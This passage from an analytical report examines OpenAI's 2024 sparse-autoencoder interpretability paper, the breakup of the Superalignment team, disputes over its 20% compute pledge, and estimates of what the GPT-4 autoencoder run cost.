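The reference list dates the writing more firmly. Someone looked up the web pages for two datasets on 21 May and a 2016 essay by Goh on 24 May. Both datasets are among the 61 classification tasks the researchers used to test for known features. Looking up sources is end-of-project work, so these dates are evidence of editing rather than new experiments. They also show that the paper was unfinished a week after news outlets reported the end of the Superalignment team.

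The paper's citations of Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet support the same conclusion. Templeton and colleagues published the study on 21 May, and the reference gives its published title and address, so the OpenAI researchers must have written at least the reference on or after that date. They cite the study several times, comparing its count of dead latents with their own and crediting it, together with *Transformer Debugger*, for the method they used to find safety-related features in GPT-2.

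Gao and colleagues may have known some of the contents of Anthropic's study before it was published. They wrote that they took their definition of a dead latent from that study. But they typically applied the same 10-million-token threshold while training their autoencoders, and they could hardly have run the whole project in the 16 days between the two publications. Either the two teams had exchanged details beforehand, or the OpenAI researchers noticed the match later and credited Anthropic.

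The acknowledgments thank several of the Anthropic study's authors, including Adly Templeton, for discussions, so an exchange is plausible. One of them, Trenton Bricken, also commented on an earlier version of OpenAI's manuscript. OpenAI's researchers were thus free enough to show an unpublished draft to someone at a rival company. This counts in OpenAI's favour on openness, but the paper does not date the exchange, which may have happened while Leike was still there.

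The most demanding work, training the 16-million-latent autoencoder on GPT-4, is undated. If the researchers did it before mid-May, they mainly needed OpenAI to keep paying their salaries, give them a few weeks to finish writing, and let them publish. That would have been much easier to grant than a large allocation of chips.

### Leike's remark about forthcoming work

In his posts of 17 May, as thezvi reproduced them, Leike listed his team's achievements, including "automated interpretability", the approach behind the 2023 study of neurons. He added, "More exciting stuff is coming out soon."

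He did not name a paper. The autoencoder study fits his remark because it came out 20 days later and continued the interpretability work he had just mentioned. The critic paper and the prover-verifier paper also fit, and he may have had all three in mind. The remark shows that the team had results close to publication when he left, so OpenAI could release research after the dissolution without making any new commitment to safety research.

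Leike evidently also expected OpenAI to allow the work to be published. In the same series of posts he criticised the company for several things, but did not complain that anyone had stopped his team from publishing. This is reasonable evidence that permission to publish was not among the team's main problems.

### The thanks to David Farhi

Gao and colleagues thank Leike and Sutskever, and then David Farhi "for supporting our work after their departure." This is the most direct evidence in the paper that the project had backing inside OpenAI after its leaders left.

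MIT Technology Review's undated speaker profile, *David Farhi*, describes Farhi as a research lead who had led OpenAI's project to master the video game Dota 2. According to the Computer History Museum's *David Farhi*, he joined that project in 2018, led it in 2019, and later worked on Minecraft and large language models. Neither profile gives his position in May 2024. He may have become the researchers' manager when OpenAI reassigned them, or been a senior colleague who took an interest.

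The word "supporting" is vague. Farhi might have secured chips for a last round of experiments, protected the researchers' time while the company moved them to other groups, helped the paper through internal approval, or just offered encouragement. Only 23 days passed between the announcement of Sutskever's exit and the paper's release, and the researchers spent part of that time on references.

The sentence thanking Farhi fits two explanations about equally well. The work may have survived because Farhi stepped in; if the company as a whole had backed the project, the researchers might have had no reason to single anyone out. But researchers also thank new managers out of politeness, and they rarely thank an employer as such.

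Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, is one of the seven people thanked in the acknowledgments for discussions about autoencoders. The person taking over OpenAI's research had therefore already talked to the team about the project, although the acknowledgments do not show when, or whether he thought it deserved more resources.

Most of the people who wrote the acknowledgments still worked for OpenAI, so they had reasons to be tactful about the company. Even so, they wrote that they were "deeply grateful" to Leike, and OpenAI published this under its own name less than three weeks after he had publicly criticised it. They also thanked Saunders twice, and he had signed the *Right to Warn* letter two days before the paper came out. OpenAI evidently did not insist on removing its critics from the acknowledgments.

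The thanks to Farhi and the dates make it unlikely that OpenAI cut the project off when its leaders left. Someone with standing helped the researchers, and they had time to finish. The acknowledgments of a finished paper wouldn't show whether the company wanted another project of this kind.

### The conference version

The version that Gao and colleagues published at ICLR in 2025 still credits the project to the "Superalignment Interpretability team", almost a year after OpenAI had dissolved it. The appendix still describes Leike and Sutskever as having managed and led the team, and the paper lists all nine authors under OpenAI. The researchers had revised other passages, for instance to state more plainly how much of the autoencoder's reconstruction their simple explanations failed to capture. They left the credit unchanged, presumably because it was accurate when they did the work.

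The June 2024 version has acknowledgments before the references, but the 2025 conference version does not have them there. ICLR's reviewers are not told who wrote a paper, so authors leave acknowledgments out of their submissions and do not always restore them later. The main text and contributions appendix of the 2025 version show which team did the research, but not that its leaders had left before publication or that Farhi supported the work after they left.

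## What Leike and other insiders said about compute and priority

Of the Superalignment team's two leaders, only Leike criticised OpenAI when he left. In his posts of 17 May 2024 he complained about the company's priorities, its safety culture and his team's access to compute. These complaints cover different periods and different parts of the company, though people often quote them together.

Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities", and that they had finally reached a "breaking point". Goldman and Kahn reported his complaint that OpenAI's safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years. Both complaints are about the whole company, and the second covers a period that began before the Superalignment team existed.

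Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months, that it was "sometimes" struggling for compute, and that its research was getting harder and harder to do. He gave no figures, did not mention the 20% pledge, and did not name a project that had failed for lack of chips. Any research group might sometimes run short when chips are scarce, so his complaint about compute was modest. He ended by asking OpenAI's employees to "ship" a cultural change, which suggests that he thought attitudes were a bigger problem than hardware.

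### What Fortune's sources said

Four days later, Kahn published an investigation in Fortune based on half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI set a compute budget for each team and reassessed it every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models.

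According to these sources, the Superalignment team's budget never came close to 20%, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

These details make the account more credible than a general complaint, because they are specific enough for OpenAI to deny. But Kahn didn't report how often OpenAI granted other teams' flex requests. If it refused most requests from every team, the refusals would show that chips were scarce, not that the company undervalued safety research.

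Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then took him back, but one said that the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources also said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its share.

When the shortage began would help explain its cause. If it began after November, the team could have lost compute because it no longer had Sutskever to argue for its budget, or because executives resented his part in the firing. If it began in July 2023, OpenAI was withholding the compute even while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was leading the team. Both accounts could be partly right if access was poor from the start and got worse later.

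Sutskever's testimony makes revenge a less obvious explanation for the refusals. He said in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that most of the screenshots in his memo against Altman came from Murati, one of the executives involved in refusing the team's requests (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). She may simply have been trying to stretch a limited budget.

One source told Kahn that the lack of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. Its publications are a poor measure of how much work the shortage prevented, since a project that doesn't get compute usually produces no paper.

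### What the 20% pledge promised

OpenAI promised in July 2023 to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. It is fairly clear that this meant 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, not compute it acquired later. Later summaries often drop this condition. Tech Brew, for example, described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. If OpenAI's total compute grew tenfold, 20% of the July 2023 amount would be only 2% of the new total.

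The schedule is much less clear. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20%, and described several possible readings. Part of the confusion is that a company can count compute as chips, which it can use for years, or as a fixed amount of chip time, which it uses up. A fifth of the chips for four years is 20% every year, while a fifth of a fixed amount of chip time, spread evenly over four years, is 5% of that amount a year.

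The table compares the readings. Each percentage is a share of the computing OpenAI could have done in one year with the compute it had secured by July 2023.

| Reading | Each of the first three years | Fourth year | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 5% each year | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Most of it in the fourth year | 1–2% | 14–17% | 20% |

The most generous reading would give the team four times as much compute as either of the others. All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got anything close to 20% of the July 2023 compute, so OpenAI was not following that reading. But the team lasted less than a year, and the least generous schedule would have required OpenAI to give it very little compute by May 2024.

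Leaving most of the compute until the fourth year would have had some logic, because the team would have needed the most compute late in the project, to scale up its planned automated alignment researcher. It still sounds like an excuse, since OpenAI had set itself four years to solve the problem. The team would also have wanted to know in 2023 if it was getting a large allocation in 2026, and Kahn's source said that nobody told them.

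The announcement was also unclear about who would receive the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, so it did not explicitly reserve the whole 20% for the Superalignment team. It also introduced the team and the 20% in a single sentence, so most readers took the compute to be the team's, and Kahn described it that way.

### The New Yorker's estimate of 1% to 2%

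In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that the Superalignment team actually received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. A researcher on the team said that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips" (a cluster is a large group of connected chips). The blogger thezvi quoted the passage from their investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, in *OpenAI #16*.

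Older chips do less work per hour, so if the 1–2% is a share of OpenAI's chips, the team's share of the company's computing power was probably even lower.

The estimate is also hard to compare with the pledge because Farrow and Marantz gave a share of the company's compute, while the pledge was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had doubled by early 2024, 1–2% of the new total would equal 2–4% of the old one, which is not far below 5%, though still far below 20%. The estimate also matches the "1% or 2%" that Kahn's source imagined for the early years of a delayed schedule. The percentage alone therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

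Farrow and Marantz report a more damaging exchange, in which Leike complained to Murati about the team's resources and she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had expected OpenAI to deliver most of the compute later, she could have asked him to wait. Farrow and Marantz did not attribute the story to anyone, though Leike spoke to them on the record. If the account is accurate, at least one senior executive did not expect OpenAI to ever keep the pledge.

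Leike also told Farrow and Marantz that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". They estimated that the promised compute might be worth more than a billion dollars, and researchers who wanted to run large experiments had good reason to stay for a share of it. thezvi considered this the worst part of the affair, because people had made decisions based on a promise that OpenAI itself had proposed and its leadership then dismissed as unrealistic.

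If 20% was worth a billion dollars, then 1–2% was worth $50–100 million. The team could have received far less than OpenAI had promised and still had enough for some expensive research. This would explain why Gao and colleagues had enough compute to start training their largest GPT-4 autoencoder but not to finish.

The team's researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. The passage thezvi quoted includes no denial of the 1–2% figure.

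### OpenAI's reply to US senators

OpenAI did not answer Kahn in May 2024, but it had to respond when members of Congress raised the question that summer. Five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (U.S. Senate, 2024). They cited the original announcement and Kahn's article.

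Their question differed from the pledge. It didn't mention that the pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promise sounded larger than it was. It also asked about AI safety in general rather than superintelligence alignment, which made the promise easier to keep.

NDTV reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise. In the letter, OpenAI again limited the promise to compute it "had secured" by July 2023, but kept the senators' broader description of what the compute was for. It wrote that it had committed the compute to AI safety "over a multi-year period" and that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman made the same point publicly at about that time.

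OpenAI was partly right, because the announcement had mentioned contributions from many teams, so compute used by other teams could count towards the pledge. But OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, which it had distinguished from its existing safety work. If ordinary safety work on ChatGPT also counts, OpenAI could have met much of the pledge with work it would have done anyway.

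Under the broader definition, Murati's reported remark and Kwon's letter could also both be true. Spending 20% on everything the company classes as safety may have been quite easy, even if giving the Superalignment team 20% was never realistic. But the senators could not have checked this, because OpenAI did not say in its answer on the pledge how much compute it had used or which projects it counted.

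The four years end in July 2027. OpenAI does not appear to have published an accounting since its reply, so outsiders still cannot tell whether it is on course to keep even the broader version of the promise. The promise should have become easier to keep as the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 became a smaller share of its total.

### Evidence about OpenAI's priorities

People who were not complaining about compute also supported Leike's complaints about priorities and culture, and some of this support predates the Superalignment team. Farrow and Marantz reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, and that Altman did not mention this in hours of briefings with the board. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told them that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

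In February 2024, many OpenAI employees learned from the Wall Street Journal that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike sent a message urging him not to suggest falsely that the effort had been approved. The message is evidence that Leike was already challenging Altman roughly three months before resigning, so he did not invent the disagreement to justify leaving.

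Leike's complaint about "shiny products" also fits accounts of the launch of GPT-4o, which OpenAI presented in the week he resigned. In a letter to Altman about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, dated 1 August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) cited a Washington Post article in which several employees said that the company had "squeezed" and "skirted" safety protocols for the launch. Their complaint was about checks on a finished product, which were not the Superalignment team's job. It therefore supports Leike's claim about the company as a whole.

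Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as a person across most tasks). According to Kahn, at least six safety researchers besides Leike and Sutskever, from several teams, had left in recent months. So many departures suggest wide dissatisfaction, though some of the researchers may have left for other reasons.

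Sutskever neither confirmed nor contradicted Leike's account in the 2025 deposition. Asked why he left, he said that he "had a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company, and he did not mention compute or safety in that answer. He also said that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had increased since he left, so he had some reason to avoid harming the company.

Altman told the New Yorker, in remarks quoted by Tech Brew, that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", though OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, which concerns the risk that AI could destroy humanity, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." These remarks came two years after Leike left, so they cannot show what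 Altman thought in 2024, but they make it more plausible that the two men had disagreed about basic aims.

Some of that disagreement was probably about what safety research should be. Altman and Brockman responded to Leike by emphasizing tests of models under development, but his team studied safety for models that did not exist yet. A company that spent more on testing and less on superintelligence safety could sincerely believe it was taking safety more seriously, even if it looked to Leike as if his field had lost priority.

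### How reliable the insiders are

Leike ran the team and dealt with executives about its compute, so he knew first-hand whether it was short. He was less well placed to judge safety processes across the company. Sutskever's deposition shows how easily even a senior insider could be mistaken about them. In a memo to the board, Sutskever accused Altman of lying about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed to go through a safety board. Under questioning, he said that he had relied on what Murati told him and did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, though he had thought at the time that he did.

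The anonymous sources are harder to assess. Kahn's six and the New Yorker's four all put the team's compute far below 20%, but some of them may be the same people, so they should not count as ten independent witnesses. Kahn described his sources as familiar with the team's work, which could include people who heard about the refusals from colleagues. The New Yorker's four had worked on the team or closely with it, so they are probably better witnesses to how much compute it received.

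Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company or even to acknowledge that the clause existed. Anyone who broke it could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, and employees understood that they would also lose it if they refused to sign. For someone who had spent years at OpenAI, that equity could be worth a very large sum.

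After Vox reported the terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was changing its paperwork. The company told the senators the same thing about equity. They had also asked whether it would remove other penalties, such as excluding critics from the private sales where employees could sell their shares, but OpenAI only repeated that it would not cancel vested equity. Former employees therefore still had reason to be cautious, even after the threat to their equity was gone.

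These terms make critics somewhat more believable, since people seldom risk a lot of money to make a false complaint. This applies most to Leike, who used his own name. Anonymous sources risked less, and readers cannot check their motives. Few people spoke by name about the team's compute, but because the terms discouraged criticism and not praise, that is weak evidence that the team's other members were satisfied.

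Resentment may have biased these accounts. Kahn's sources spoke within days of the team's collapse, when some were probably angry, and anyone who blamed Altman for the board crisis might have seen an ordinary budget decision as hostile. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, soon after leaving. Even thezvi, who is scathing about Altman, thought the New Yorker article, though mostly fair, tended to make things look suspicious.

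Anger is more likely to have affected what people said about motives than about quantities. An angry researcher might wrongly believe that executives favoured products out of greed, but several people close to the team are much less likely to have mistaken an allocation near 20% for one of 1% or 2%. The claim that the team got far less than 20% is therefore well supported, while the claim that OpenAI kept its best chips for products rests mainly on what the researchers believed.

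The team's quarterly budgets and a list of its flex requests, with the decision on each, would settle most of this, especially alongside the same information for other teams. OpenAI presumably has these records. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such figures private, but OpenAI could have told the senators the team's percentage share of compute without revealing how many chips it owned.

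## What the paper's own figures show about compute

Gao and colleagues wrote in an appendix that "because of compute constraints" they could not train their largest, 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence (the point at which more training stops reducing the error). In a caption, they wrote that they "did not have time" to finish. These are the paper's only direct statements that the researchers ran short of compute, and they fit Leike's complaint. But the paper also describes a large experiment on GPT-4, a closely guarded model, so the amount of compute the team used is worth estimating.

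### What the unfinished run cost the study

A scaling law compares autoencoders of different sizes, which is only fair if all of them have finished training. The researchers therefore had to leave their largest autoencoder out of the consistent series, and they plotted its best checkpoint separately in an appendix.

The GPT-4 features that OpenAI released may be worse than the method could have produced. The 16-million-latent autoencoder began to recover known features only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through its training. The researchers suggested that training on more tokens might help with the many latents that had no single clear meaning.

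The paper's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much training was missing. In a chart of small autoencoders, one with 65,536 latents took between 2 and 8 billion tokens to converge, depending on the learning rate (how far each training step moves the settings). For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. The largest autoencoder had about 256 times as many latents, so it would have needed about 37 times as many tokens, or 70 to 290 billion, but it was trained on 40 billion. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers did not specify which language model the chart was for, and they warned that their GPT-4 trends were noisy.

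By the same reasoning, an autoencoder with 4 million latents would have needed 30 to 120 billion tokens to converge. Processing each token takes about a quarter as much compute at that size, so the researchers could probably have finished a 4-million-latent autoencoder with the compute they spent on the unfinished one. They evidently preferred a larger autoencoder to a fully trained one. That was reasonable for a paper about scale, but the shortfall resulted partly from their own choice.

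### Signs of substantial resources

Only OpenAI could have let the researchers run GPT-4 and record its activations. It also gave them smaller GPT-4-family models, with pretraining compute starting at about a millionth of GPT-4's, for their comparison of model sizes. An outside academic could not have bought the access needed for either experiment.

If GPT-4's activations at each layer are 12,288 numbers long, the largest autoencoder's encoder and decoder together contain nearly 400 billion adjustable numbers, more than twice as many as GPT-3. No single chip could hold that many, so the researchers split the autoencoder 512 ways, presumably across at least 512 chips working at once.

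Two months after OpenAI's paper, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders. The largest had about 1 million latents and trained on 16 billion tokens, and DeepMind used groups of at most 16 chips. But DeepMind also trained autoencoders on every layer of a 42-layer model, so OpenAI's one enormous run does not prove that its team had more compute in total.

Efficient software partly made up for the OpenAI team's shortage of chips. Gao and colleagues wrote that a naive version of their software could be ten times slower at the largest sizes. Most of the speedup came from skipping the latents that TopK had set to zero.

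### An estimate of what the run cost

The compute used in the largest run depends mainly on the number of latents, the number of tokens and the width of GPT-4 (the length of its list of activations). OpenAI has not published that width, so the estimate below uses GPT-3's, which is 12,288. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on LessWrong, also uses GPT-3 as a stand-in for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose width is secret too. If GPT-4 is twice as wide as GPT-3, training the autoencoder took twice the estimated compute.

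For every token, the encoder multiplies each of the 12,288 activations by a separate number for each latent and adds up the results. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, the encoder's forward pass costs:

2 × 16 million × 12,288 × 40 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10²² operations

An ordinary training step includes six calculations of this size. The encoder and decoder each need one to process the activations, and working out how to adjust the encoder and decoder takes four more. A naive implementation would therefore require about 9.4 × 10²² operations. The researchers' software did five of the six using only the few active latents, which in theory cuts the total by up to a factor of six. They reported that the sixth, the encoder's forward pass, accounted for much of the compute in practice, so the true total is probably nearer the lower figure.

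Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind major AI models, estimates that GPT-4's pretraining took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. It based this figure on the hardware and the length of the training run, and labels it "low-precision". By that estimate, training the autoencoder took 0.08% to 0.45% as much compute as pretraining GPT-4.

The researchers also had to run GPT-4 to collect its activations. Processing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, and they needed only the first five-sixths of the layers. OpenAI hasn't published how many tokens GPT-4 trained on, but if it was 10 trillion, collecting activations from 40 billion tokens took about 0.1% of pretraining compute. If it was 5 trillion, it took about 0.2%.

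| Part of the work | Operations | Share of GPT-4's pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training, encoder's forward pass only | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.08% |
| Training, naive implementation | 9.4 × 10²² | 0.45% |
| Running GPT-4 to collect activations | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.11% |
| Total, using the lower training figure | 3.9 × 10²² | 0.19% |
| Total, using the higher training figure | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.56% |

Collecting the activations may thus have taken more compute than training the autoencoder on them. It would have taken less if the researchers stored the activations and reused them, which is plausible because they trained some of their comparison autoencoders on the same 6.4 billion tokens several times.

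The total covers only the final run. The researchers also trained many smaller autoencoders, tested different learning rates, built alternative designs for comparison and presumably had some failed runs, but they did not report the compute for any of this.

One chart in the paper offers a partial check on the training figures. It plots reconstruction error against compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining, so it relies on OpenAI's own unpublished figure for GPT-4 rather than an outside estimate. In Gao and colleagues' conference version, the labels on the compute axis are a hundredfold apart and the last is 0.001%. The next would be 0.1%, so the chart probably ends before that. The lower training figure of 0.08% would just fit, but 0.45% would not. The colours for autoencoder size run past 10 million latents, which suggests that the chart includes the largest autoencoder. The check is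 loose because the chart shows the best error for each amount of compute and may leave out the later part of that autoencoder's training.

The curve fitted to the same chart also shows that extra compute would have improved reconstruction only slightly. Each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 18% of the error that more compute can remove. Going from 0.08% to 0.8% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would lower the error from about 0.19 to 0.17. A manager could have refused the team more chips for this run because the expected gain was small, even if they thought the research was important.

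### What a 1% share could buy

For comparison with the team's budget, the run and the collection of activations would have cost between $200,000 and $700,000 if each chip cost $2 an hour and sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second. That speed is about a third of the maximum for Nvidia's A100, a common chip at the time. At that speed, training alone would have taken between four days and three weeks on 512 chips.

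According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. The New Yorker's sources put the Superalignment team's share of the company's compute at 1% to 2%. One percent of $5 billion is $50 million. Even if the excluded experiments cost ten times as much as the final run, a team with that annual budget could have paid for the whole project with less than a sixth of it.

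A team with 20% could also have done the run, so the paper's publication and the run's modest size don't establish whether OpenAI kept its pledge. On the same assumptions, a study would have to use more than about 40% of GPT-4's pretraining compute before its size alone proved that a team had more than 1% for a year. That is roughly 75 to 230 times the compute estimated for this run.

By this estimate, the interpretability researchers at some point had several hundred chips running a single experiment. That rules out the more extreme complaint that OpenAI gave the team almost nothing, but it is compatible with Leike's claim that his team was "sometimes" struggling for compute.

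### How far the remark supports Leike

Researchers report compute limits so often that the phrase "compute constraints" is weak evidence of neglect. Interpretability researchers can nearly always make an autoencoder larger or train it for longer, so even a team with 20% of OpenAI's compute might have attempted 100 million latents and run short of compute too.

The remark is still some evidence about the team's share of compute, because finishing the run could have been expensive. Training the autoencoder to convergence would have cost between about $200,000 and $4 million more, depending on how many more tokens it needed and how efficient the software was. The highest figure is nearly everything a team with a 1% share could spend in a month, and the interpretability researchers were only a few of the team's roughly 25 people. With a 20% share, the team would have had more than $80 million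 a month and could easily have covered even that figure. An unfinished run is therefore somewhat more likely if the team had a small share, as Leike's account implies.

At the bottom of the range, however, a team with 1% could have finished the run with about a twentieth of its monthly compute. In that case, the annual total was not the obstacle. The researchers may have been unable to get 512 suitable chips at the same time, or other Superalignment projects may have needed them more. This is plausible because "did not have time" and "compute constraints" appear in the same sentence, and a team with a fixed number of chips can always get more computation by waiting. The wait might have been days or months, and the researchers were finishing the paper while OpenAI was breaking up their team.

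The 2025 conference version repeats the statement about compute constraints and still gives 40 billion tokens for the largest autoencoder. Either nobody resumed the run between the two versions, or the researchers did not report it. Researchers rarely redo their most expensive experiment for a conference, so the unchanged figure adds little to the case against OpenAI.

### Records that would distinguish the accounts

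The most useful document would be the plan written before the largest run started. If the researchers planned to train on 200 billion tokens but stopped at 40 billion because they lost access to the chips, the run would be a concrete example of what Leike complained about. If they planned on 40 billion from the start, the remark in the appendix would be closer to a routine apology.

OpenAI's scheduling logs would show when the run took place, which chips it used and why it ended. The dates matter because most of Kahn's sources thought access to compute got worse after November 2023. A run that ended because another team's job took over its chips would support their account, especially if that job was for a product.

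The team's requests for "flex" compute would show whether the researchers asked for enough to finish and what McGrew told them. If they never asked, they may have thought the run was good enough, or they may have stopped asking after earlier refusals. Only their messages from the time could show which.

These records cover only a single run, and checking whether OpenAI was keeping the 20% pledge would require company-wide totals and whatever schedule OpenAI had in mind for delivering the compute.

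## How OpenAI presented the paper and how others read it

OpenAI released a blog post, the paper, code, a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing features. GPT-2 is openly available, so anyone could download its autoencoders and repeat the tests. But OpenAI did not release the 16-million-latent GPT-4 autoencoder, so outsiders could not check most of the GPT-4 results.

The company gave no reason for this in the post, but it was probably keeping details of GPT-4's design secret. For each latent, the decoder has one number for every entry in GPT-4's residual stream, so anyone with the file could have learned the model's width by counting them. Outsiders could have done little else with the file, because they had no access to GPT-4's activations.

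Willison noticed that the website offered only 65,536 features, about 0.4% of the GPT-4 autoencoder's latents, and showed them responding to text from a public dataset instead of OpenAI's own training data. But visitors could jump to a random feature, and some of these made little sense, so OpenAI was willing to show the method's failures as well as its best examples. Willison found one feature that seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty.

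### The blog post

OpenAI did not mention the Superalignment team, its dissolution or its leaders' departures in the post. Companies rarely discuss staffing in a research announcement, and the paper did credit the team and refer to the departures. But the omission matters more than usual because OpenAI also described work it planned to do next. It hoped the features would soon be useful for "monitoring and steering" language models, and planned to test this in its frontier models, its most capable ones. Monitoring means watching for features that signal a problem, and steering means changing features to alter what a model does. OpenAI gave no date and did not say who would do the tests now that the team was gone.

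Gao and colleagues were more cautious, listing steering and the detection of unusual behaviour only as possible applications to study. They also shared the paper on LessWrong, where one of them guessed that the main problems with autoencoders would take a year or two to work out. The same researcher thought GPT-4 was probably not doing anything dangerous internally, and expected most of the benefit to come from understanding how such models work.

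OpenAI also wrote in the post that its methods "scale better than existing work" and that earlier work had not been shown to scale well. The comparison is defensible, since far fewer of OpenAI's latents were dead, but OpenAI did not name Anthropic in the post or mention its very similar work on features from Claude 3 Sonnet, published 16 days earlier.

### Altman and Brockman's answer to Leike

OpenAI's leaders had already defended its safety work in May. Altman first answered Leike's criticism in a short post on X, agreeing that the company had "a lot more to do" and promising to write more. Brockman published the longer reply, signed "Sam and Greg", on 18 May. A developers' forum reproduced it under the title *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*.

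Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of advanced AI, called for international governance, worked to release GPT-4 safely, and kept monitoring it for abuse. They also cited its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for assessing whether new models could cause severe harm. They said future systems would act on users' behalf, which would require much more safety work, and that OpenAI would accept delays to releases if a model did not meet its safety bar.

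They did not answer Leike's complaint about compute or mention the 20% pledge. They could have said that the team's budget was adequate or that the company would increase it, and people could easily have held them to either statement later. A promise to delay unsafe releases addresses his complaint about products, but a company could keep that promise and still give long-term research too few chips.

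Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* called the reply long-winded and vague, and took it to mean that OpenAI preferred to test real products as it developed them rather than try to anticipate "some hypothetical super AI". That is a fair reading of the emphasis, since Altman and Brockman wrote at length about rigorous testing and learning from deployment. But they also listed scalable oversight among the problems OpenAI needed to solve. Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI whose work people cannot easily judge, had been central to the Superalignment team's plan. Altman and Brockman also promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales". The June paper was an example of such research, though they had not specifically committed to interpretability.

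Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) presented OpenAI's reply as forced by the departures. Axios thought the resignations might reveal a wider split, but thought it at least as likely that they were the "last gasp of dissent" over OpenAI's strategy of moving quickly.

### The case for spreading safety researchers through the company

Bloomberg Law reported the integration of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI defended as a way to achieve its safety goals. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said the change had begun "weeks ago". Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote that her publication had reported on the Wednesday, two days before Leike explained his resignation, that the research team had absorbed the group.

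If the change began weeks earlier, OpenAI started it while Leike was still in charge, and the two leaders' departures were not the original reason for it. OpenAI had an incentive to say the change began earlier, because a planned reorganisation looks better than a collapse. Leike did not complain about such a plan in his posts, so it is unclear from the public record whether he knew of it or had agreed to it.

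There are reasons to integrate safety researchers with other teams whether or not OpenAI acted in good faith. Several AI safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information that a separate team could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Its researchers can also study problems that model developers don't recognise, or make tools that those developers never use.

Interpretability researchers have particular reason to work close to model development, because they need activations from the newest models and their tools are useful only if somebody applies them. Gizmodo (2024) reported that OpenAI cofounder John Schulman's team was taking over Superalignment's responsibilities. Schulman's team fine-tuned models after their main training, the stage when developers shape their behavior. Researchers who wanted to use features to steer a model would have had good reason to work with that team. Gizmodo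 also reported that it was unclear who would continue the Superalignment team's projects.

OpenAI made the same argument in July 2026, when it merged its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) added that a central safety team can become a place where colleagues file warnings instead of acting on them.

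Critics of integration think a dedicated team is more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. A safety group that reports to the head of research may also find it harder to delay a product. But the Superalignment team was separate, and this gave it only a say in decisions, not control over its compute budget.

Integration could have made that weakness worse. Leike could complain to Murati about his team's compute because he was responsible for the team. Once its researchers worked for several managers with other goals, their share of compute could fall with no single leader responsible for defending it. Holmes was also concerned that the new structure appeared to give Altman more direct power. He noted that the new safety committee was made up of Altman and three other directors, who together were half of the board.

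### Publication as a sign of support

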